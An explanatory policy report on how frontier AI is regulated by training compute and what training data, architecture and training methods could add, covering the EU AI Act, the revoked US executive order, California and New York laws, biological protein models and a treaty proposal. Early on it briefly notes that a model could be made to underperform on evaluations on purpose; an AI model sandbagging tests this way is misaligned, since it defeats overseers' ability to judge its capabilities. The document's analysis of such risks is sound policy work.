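# Risk indicators for frontier AI other than compute: training data, model architecture and training methods

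## Why regulators look for stand-ins for risk, and why compute came first

A risk indicator for frontier AI is a measurable fact about a model, or about how its developer made it, that stands in for the risk the model poses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They set a threshold above which legal duties begin, such as notifying an authority, testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting the model against theft.

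In principle, a regulator could set limits on risk itself, as regulators in other industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has little comparable history from which to calculate such probabilities, and the paper considers current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide anything on their own. Capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do, are easier to carry out and still fairly closely tied to risk. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that a company could make its model underperform on purpose.

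Evaluations also can't begin until there is a model to test, and some duties have to start earlier. Thieves can steal a model during training, for example, so security measures are most useful if they are in place when training starts. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, three to twelve months before training a developer has a rough idea of the model's size and the most compute it could use. Small-scale experiments refine the estimate two to six weeks before the start, and in the last days the developer commits the machines. Training typically takes two to six months. Final figures are available only at the end, which Erben and colleagues judge too late for preventive regulation.

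### How developers make a model

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in an architecture, which defines the model's components, how they connect and how information moves through them. Training adjusts the parameters, and for a language model it begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The loss is the size of the remaining error.

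Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, people or a program score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on part of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost.

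### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It measures an amount of work, like the distance a car has travelled, and not the speed of the machine. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, runs at up to 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. For large language models built on the transformer, the architecture that nearly all of them share, a simple formula gives the total:

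C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and tracing the error back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

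The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much.

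A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it reached. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues examined, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference matters little when the thresholds under discussion are a factor of ten apart.

Which compute to count is more disputed than how to measure it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the known relation between compute and loss concerns pre-training, and because other companies fine-tune a model many times after its release. The European Commission counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation,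 so a distilled model's compute count can be much lower than its abilities would suggest.

### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Heim and Koessler set out the case for using compute as an indicator of risk: more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

The link from compute to loss is the best established. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, to the results of many training runs, and loss falls quite regularly along them as compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models that has the same shape. But each curve holds only for a given state of the art, because better data, architectures and training procedures reach the same loss with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, cites research estimating that, for language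 models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held, after two and a half years a run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve what took 10^26 FLOP at the start.

The link between loss and capability is weaker, because loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, while a capability concerns a particular task. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and argue that a test with partial credit would show gradual improvement. They may well be right, but this does not help a regulator much, because in many dangerous tasks only a fully correct answer is useful. Post-training weakens the link further. In one experiment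 that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after fine-tuning that used about 2% as much compute as its original training.

How much risk a capability creates depends largely on things outside the model, such as how many people are willing and able to cause harm, whether the capability helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, utilities and governments would cope with an attack. Some risks shrink as models improve, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute does not measure how widely a model is distributed and adopted, which determines how many people a fault can reach.

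The imprecision in these links compounds. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9 and their errors were independent, then in a simple linear model compute would correlate with risk at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With links of 0.7, the figure would be 0.34. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the last link. Risk is hard to measure directly, which is also why regulators use stand-ins for it. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and Erben and colleagues think that pre-training has become less closely connected to capability as developers rely more on other stages.

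### Compute as a first filter

Compute came first mainly for practical reasons. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues contrast it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and share without leaving much trace. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and the data centre's owner can check how much computing took place without seeing the developer's secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same technique gets a weaker model. Compute is expensive enough that a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26 FLOP.

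Two general compute thresholds have shaped the debate. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that this threshold still stood in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The tenfold gap between the thresholds reflected different aims. By mid-2024 the European threshold already covered several models on the market, including, by outside estimates,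 GPT-4, whereas no developer had officially reported a model above the American one.

Heim and Koessler argue that such a threshold should serve as a first filter to identify the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what safeguards they need. On this view, the cruder the indicator, the lighter the duties it should trigger directly. European law already does something similar for websites. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, but the user count doesn't determine what the assessment will find. The AI Act also lets a provider above 10^25 FLOP try to persuade the Commission, for instance with benchmark results, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

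If a filter stops a harmless model, the developer loses time and money on an evaluation, which then clears the model. No evaluation follows when the filter misses a dangerous model, so the mistake goes uncorrected. A fair number of false alarms is therefore acceptable in an indicator used as a filter, but it should miss very few dangerous models. A compute threshold is most likely to miss small, specialised ones.

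### Biological AI models

The main example is the biological AI model, which learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and performs biological tasks. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, resembles a language model but learned from large numbers of protein sequences, and it has a wider range of uses than AlphaFold 2. Biological models typically output a sequence, a structure or a score, which takes training to interpret and laboratory work to use, whereas a chatbot answers in sentences that a layperson can follow. Chatbots cause concern largely because they could help people with little expertise, while the concern about biological models is more that they could extend what experts can do.

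Compute is a poor guide to the risk of specialised biological tools. According to Heim and Koessler, these tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models, their abilities depend much more on data quality, and they have no established scaling laws. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover a large number of developers, many of them presumably academic groups. The American order nonetheless set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that threshold made sense.

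The European threshold has a further gap because it applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission generally expects such a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and gives a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example that doesn't qualify. A model that generates only protein sequences presumably wouldn't qualify either, however much compute was used to train it.

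### Data, architecture and training

Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to an AI model. Algorithms include both the architecture and the training method, so setting compute aside leaves three kinds of indicator. Data indicators concern what a model learned from, such as whether its training set contained biological sequences or measurements of what those sequences do. Architecture indicators concern how the model is built, such as whether it can carry out long chains of reasoning in its internal numbers, where no human can read them. Training indicators cover the method, such as heavy use of reinforcement learning or distillation, as well as what the developer rewards, what the model can access while it learns, and who supervises the training.

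Lawmakers could use any of these to replace compute or to add to it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some would avoid them altogether because they consider compute a poor proxy for risk, while others think they can work alongside more direct measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using compute alone.

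Adding an indicator to a compute threshold can make a rule cover more models or fewer. A rule that covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP *or* on a certain kind of data covers more, and could include a small biological model that the compute threshold alone would miss. If the rule requires both, fewer harmless models face an evaluation, but every low-compute model is still exempt. The American order was in between, because the type of data determined which compute threshold applied.

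The evidence an indicator needs depends on which of these jobs it is meant to do. An indicator that replaces compute must sort general-purpose models by risk at least as well as compute does, and be as easy to establish before training begins. The standard is lower for an indicator that adds to the models compute flags. It must find dangerous models that compute misses, without adding so many harmless ones that the regulator cannot examine them all. An indicator that exempts models flagged by compute must very rarely exempt a dangerous one, because that model would escape the evaluation that compute alone would have triggered.

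## What laws, bills and treaty proposals already say about data, architecture and training

Laws, bills and treaty proposals consider more than compute, but they seldom let another fact about a model trigger duties by itself. Most use a threshold number of computing operations to decide whether a duty applies. The training data, architecture or training method either changes that threshold or helps an official reach a judgement. The clearest use of training data is in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set a lower threshold for biological models.

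### The biological clause in the American order

Section 4.2(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", compared with 10^26 for other models. Such data record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected the parameters against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour.

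Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary did so. The order was ultimately aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which it defines by their data, training method, size and capabilities. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, as in next-token prediction). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and it performs well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Protein models fit this definition badly, since protein sequences are hardly broad data and some prominent biological models have fewer than ten billion parameters. The provisional thresholds therefore covered models that the order's own definition would arguably have excluded.

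The clause also left unclear which developers it covered. It required "companies" to report on models, while the duty to report large computing clusters, a few lines later, applied to companies, individuals and other organisations. On a natural reading, a university group that trained a protein model did not have to report it, although academic groups build many of these models. The required red-team results also suited protein models poorly. They covered help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, and the last three make little sense for a model that outputs protein sequences.

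The order does not explain why the thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Heim and Koessler's estimate that biological tools need about a hundred times less compute would justify only part of the difference. The drafters probably wanted each threshold to capture the largest models of its kind. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes one protein model above the biological threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model three years older. Every biological model was far below 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^23 covered a small number of them.

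If that was the reasoning, the number reflects how large biological models were in 2023, not a finding that they become dangerous at 10^23 operations. Biden's order also commissioned research on the danger, which suggests that the drafters knew they lacked evidence and meant the threshold to be provisional. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess which types of model might help someone make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Defense was to commission a National Academies study of models trained on biological data and of the risks of using government datasets, especially those on pathogens, for training.

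The reporting duty lasted only about a year, too short a time to test it properly. Reporting was due to begin within 90 days of the order, which was revoked in January 2025. The revocation also ended the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to replace the provisional numbers with something better. The one model that Epoch AI describes as over the biological threshold came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, which an American reporting rule presumably couldn't cover.

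### What "primarily" could mean

The order does not define "biological sequence data" or "primarily". Epoch AI takes "primarily" to mean a majority of the training data, and on that reading a developer can avoid the lower threshold by adding text. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. Most of its training data was text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch AI also considers a hypothetical model trained with 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens. Public databases hold roughly seven billion protein sequences. If an average sequence has 250 building blocks and each is one token, the sequences total about 1.75 trillion tokens, or less than a fifth of the data. The model could train on all of them and still meet neither threshold.

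Token counts also depend on how developers choose to divide the data. Suppose a model is trained on 600 billion letters of DNA and 400 billion tokens of text. If each letter of DNA is one token, 60% of the data is biological. If each token is six letters, as in some models, the same DNA makes up 100 billion tokens, or 20% of the total. A developer could therefore cross the threshold in either direction without changing the training data.

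A regulator might instead ask what share of the compute went into biological data. For a single run of one model this makes no difference, because in the formula C ≈ 6ND every token takes the same amount of compute. It matters when training has several stages. Suppose a company takes a language model that someone else trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and continues the training on protein sequences alone, using 4 × 10^23 operations. Biological data then account for about 7% of the compute over the model's whole history, but all of the compute in the company's own run, which is four times the threshold. The clause does not specify which share counts.

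The third reading would define the clause's scope by purpose and cover any model built for biological tasks. This would close the gap for mixed training data, but it departs from the clause's wording, which concerns what the model was trained on. Developers could also easily describe a model's purpose in whatever way suits them. None of these readings settles whether "sequence data" includes a protein's three-dimensional shape or laboratory measurements of what it does. Later proposals rank biological data by hazard, which avoids treating a harmless plant gene and a dangerous virus alike.

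### Annex XIII of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no separate threshold for biological models. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act lists criteria for the Commission to weigh in this decision. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

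Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the compute used in training, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy and adaptability, and the tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
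- the number of registered end users

Of these criteria, only the number of business users has a cut-off value (10,000), and the annex doesn't assign the criteria weights. The list doesn't include architecture or training method. It includes biological sequences as model inputs or outputs, whereas the American clause concerned their use as training data. The same models usually meet both descriptions, but inputs and outputs are easier to check because anyone with access to a model can see them, while the training data may be known only to the developer.

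*Recital 111* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and says the threshold should be adjusted as technology progresses and supplemented with other indicators. It also says thresholds and tests should be strong predictors of how general a model is, what it can do and what systemic risk it poses. That is a demanding standard for an indicator such as training data or architecture, and it is not obvious that compute itself meets it. The Commission can adjust the threshold and add indicators by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it wouldn't need a new law to try one.

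Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can use architecture and training as evidence when it disputes the systemic-risk label. The Commission strongly advises the provider to describe, besides benchmark results, anything else that bears on capability, including the model's architecture, the number of training examples, how the provider selected and processed the data, and its training techniques. The Commission judges all this evidence together, which reduces the risk of exempting a model because of one misleading indicator.

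Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot get an exemption by pointing to existing or planned safeguards. A provider that had removed dangerous biology from its training data might argue that the removal affects what the model can do and is not a safeguard. This argument would probably fail for a leading model, because the legal test is whether the model as a whole matches the most advanced ones, and losing one dangerous skill would not change that.

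The European Commission can already obtain much of the information needed for indicators other than compute. According to its *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on architecture, the training process, training data, compute and energy use. They must supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation unless their model poses systemic risk. This exemption matters for biology because developers publish many biological models openly.

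Compute also determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. Under the Commission's test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, regardless of what the new data contains. A company could therefore fine-tune a large language model on hazardous biological data without becoming its provider, as long as the fine-tuning stayed below that threshold.

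### Why a protein model may fall outside European law

These rules and the power to designate apply only to general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because companies can't easily check this, paragraph 17 of the European Commission's guidelines offers a simpler indicator. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

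The Commission's draft of this test set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. After a consultation, the Commission raised it to 10^23 because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups and existed only for research. The draft also let providers rebut the presumption by pointing to the modality or other characteristics of the training data, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

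In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025), a health-security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, describes how biological models could fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI. Some of these models exceed 10^23 FLOP, but they produce protein or DNA sequences, which the guidelines do not mention, so a developer could reasonably conclude that they aren't general-purpose. A model that isn't general-purpose can't pose systemic risk in the legal sense, although the Commission's own code of practice for general-purpose models counts biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks. Hopkins finds this contradictory, since biological models might make an attack far more destructive, while chatbots mainly make one easier to attempt.

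Hopkins proposes two ways to close the gap without a new law. The AI Office could state that "language" in paragraph 17 includes the language of proteins and DNA, or it could rely on paragraph 20, under which a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently.

The proposal to reinterpret "language" is the weaker one, although the guidelines never specify human language and developers do describe their models as reading the language of life. The Commission says it chose language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Hopkins replies that ESM3-large, the biggest version of EvolutionaryScale's protein model, does all three in the language of proteins, but this uses the word "communicate"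 very loosely. The Commission also noted in footnotes that text includes computer code and audio includes speech, and it could have included proteins there if it had meant to. Its example of a weather model, which doesn't qualify, also extends to models of "physical systems", a description that could fit proteins.

Paragraph 20 is more promising, and its application depends on whether a model can be general within a single field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for the ESM3 family. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure, find sequences that fit a given structure, predict function and improve a design step by step. Whether these are a "wide range of distinct tasks" or variations on one task is debatable, and the Act's explanatory passages support both readings.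 One suggests that any model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Another lists text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible content. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated" at present.

The compute condition may also be harder for ESM3 to meet than they suggest. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. But for a model of that size and the 771 billion tokens they report, 6ND gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching their figure would have required some 165 passes through the data. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed only a little over two passes, and Hopkins also assigns about 10^24 FLOP to that version. Training the free version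 therefore probably took well below 10^23 FLOP. Even if the Commission accepted proteins as a language, paragraph 17 would then cover the large model, which users can reach only through a filtered service, but not the small one, which anyone can run at home.

Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the duties to assess and reduce biological risk would apply only if the Commission also designated it under Annex XIII, because every ESM3 model is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The biological criterion in the annex would help, but it applies only to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term and would combine it with a revision of the guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the Act to cover any model that meets the Annex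 XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose, or regulate biological models through other laws, such as export controls or the proposed European Biotech Act.

Hopkins prefers general guidance to decisions about individual models, which could treat similar models differently and overlook those that nobody brings to the office's attention. Hopkins argues that wider coverage need not hold back useful research, because the strictest duties would fall only on the most powerful models and the Act exempts models developed solely for research. That exemption seems to protect a university's internal work better than a commercial release.

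The legal gap is well established, but how much it matters depends on how dangerous the models are, and researchers disagree about that. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make several steps towards a biological attack easier, but they acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, based on the model's documentation and untested by experiment. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

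### How the Commission has responded

The European Commission doesn't appear to have answered Hopkins publicly. Its FAQ repeats the test of language, images and video, says there can be exceptions in both directions, and does not mention proteins or DNA. In July 2026 a law known as the Digital Omnibus amended several parts of the AI Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, lists none that concern biological models and gives 10^23 FLOP as the current threshold.

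The Commission has focused more on the compute threshold than on possible additions to it. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. Dozens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

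In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. The experts' work had already informed the Commission's guidelines. One is the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues. The others propose ways to decide whether a model is general-purpose, whether a modified model behaves differently enough to count as new, and whether a model has high-impact capabilities. They also examine safety benchmarks and a model's reach as evidence of systemic risk. None of the six focuses mainly on training data, architecture or training methods. The Commission's advisers have concentrated on measuring what a finished model does and how many people it reaches. These measures are closer to the risk, but they come too late for duties that must begin before training.

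### American state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to later stages. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so a specialised protein model would fall outside the law even if its training compute exceeded the threshold.

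SB 53 contains no indicator based on biological data or architecture. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the legislature should update the law's definitions in light of technical developments and research. The department can only recommend changes, so a better indicator would still need the legislature's approval.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made by distilling one of these, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A much smaller model could therefore come under the law because of the model it had learned from, regardless of its own operation count. The European guidelines, by contrast, leave the stronger model's training out of the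 compute count. Enforcing the New York rule would require knowing where the training data came from, which is awkward when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid such use. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar defines the systems it covers by capability. The bill, which MeriTalk reports they introduced in September 2026, would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify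 to match human performance. The summary mentions no amount of compute, type of data or architecture. *Reason* magazine reported in November 2026 that the ban would extend to systems with certain "precursor" traits.

A definition by capability comes closest to what the sponsors fear, but developers would find it hard to know in advance whether a planned training run is legal, because a model can't be tested before it exists. This uncertainty would be serious, since the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of a company. Sanders and Casar address the problem partly by proposing to pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and set up model reviews. The agency would have to decide what counts as advanced, and would probably need a measurable proxy to do so.

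### A treaty that restricts training methods

The most far-reaching use of training methods is in a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The institute considers such AI likely to cause human extinction.

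The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the European systemic-risk threshold and would have ruled out models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

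They don't think a limit on compute would stay effective by itself. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run of 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years, and developers could reach the forbidden level of ability without anyone's approval. They worry more about sudden advances, which give little warning. By the same estimate, the transformer architecture alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits wouldn't apply to it.

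The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In the monitored range, developers could use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist, and inspectors would treat a new algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. According to the proposal, enforcement should be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

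The treaty's whitelist would forbid every training method until the coalition approved it, so regulators would not need evidence that each new method tends to produce dangerous models. They would need that evidence to treat a method as a risk indicator. The whitelist would also forbid useful methods, including some that might make AI safer. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity. They would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but regulators would then have to decide when a model is narrow, which is also a difficulty in Europe. ESM3-large, at about 10^24 FLOP, would be almost exactly at their upper limit.

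The table lists what each text uses to decide which models it covers.

| Text | Indicator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Compute above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the training data are primarily biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models only | In force |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, data, compute, inputs and outputs (including biological sequences), capabilities and reach, weighed by the Commission | In force |
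| European Commission guidelines, paragraphs 17 and 20 | Compute above 10^23 FLOP and output of language, images or video, with exceptions for actual generality | In use, not legally binding |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10^26 operations, including later modifications; developer's revenue for the heaviest duties | Law, with yearly review of definitions from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Compute above 10^26 operations and its cost, or distillation from such a model | Signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments |
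| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues | Compute above 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, plus approved training methods | Proposal only |

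## Comparing the candidates on paper: what makes an indicator usable

Few of these laws and proposals explain why they rely on one indicator and not another. Heim and Koessler compare eleven facts that a regulator could use to sort general-purpose models, from a model's architecture to the harm it has already done, by rating each on the same seven tests. The ratings are their own judgement as of mid-2024, and they call this part of their analysis preliminary.

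### The seven tests

An indicator should correlate with risk, because otherwise a rule based on it burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones. It should be easy to measure, so that companies can tell whether the law applies to them and two regulators reach the same answer about the same model. Outsiders should also be able to verify it, to guard against false reports.

An indicator should also be difficult to circumvent. A developer circumvents it by getting below the threshold while keeping the dangerous capability, for instance by making a model do badly on a particular benchmark. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from ordinary progress. If better algorithms let everyone train a given model with less compute, more dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold, but no one has circumvented it, and the remedy is to update the threshold.

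If a regulator can know the indicator before development, duties such as protection against theft can begin on time. If the indicator correlates with cost, the rule is less likely to cover startups and university groups that couldn't afford to comply. An indicator is also more usable if its threshold rarely needs updating, since a rule may be out of date between revisions. With compute, it isn't clear whether the next revision should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it because they bring smaller developers into its scope. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it.

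No candidate does well on every criterion. Direct estimates of risk, for example, rate high for correlation but low for ease of measurement. The table gives the ratings for five of the eleven candidates and leaves out the frequency of updates, which is "medium" for all five.

| Test | Architecture and training algorithm | Number of parameters | Amount and quality of data | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
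|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high | High | Low to medium |
| Available before development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Medium | High | Medium to high | High | Medium |
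| Correlation with cost | Low to medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Medium to high |

### The reasons behind the ratings

Architecture and training algorithm rate lowest. Heim and Koessler accept that both affect what a model can do, but much less than compute does. Both are also hard to express as a number because they have many interacting dimensions. For example, a certain number of layers may work well with one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and badly with another. Improvements often come in jumps, so there is no smooth scale on which to set a threshold.

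Anyone with access to a model can count its parameters, but the number isn't a reliable measure of capability. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, can have many more parameters than an ordinary model without being more capable. Developers can also prune a model, deleting parameters that contribute little, with hardly any loss of capability. The amount of training data is easy to count too, but the data's quality matters as much, and there is no standard way to measure it. Compute already reflects the number of parameters and the amount of data, because the formula 6ND multiplies them, but it doesn't reflect data quality.

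Of the five indicators, capability evaluations are the most closely tied to risk. The paper's text describes them less favorably than its table does, calling them "very challenging" to carry out and much harder to verify than compute. An outside body may have to repeat the tests, and published results could reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors. Based on the text, both "medium" ratings in the table should probably be lower.

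Compute equals or beats architecture, parameters and data on every test, so a regulator who wanted a single indicator available before training would have no reason, on these ratings, to choose one of the other three. The table is less helpful for deciding whether to add a second indicator to compute. It combines the amount of data with its quality and has no entry for the kind of data, such as the biological sequences in the American clause. It also rates architecture as a whole, although a regulator might need to know only one thing about it, such as whether the model can carry out long chains of reasoning that nobody can read. Answering that yes-or-no question may be much easier than measuring a whole design.

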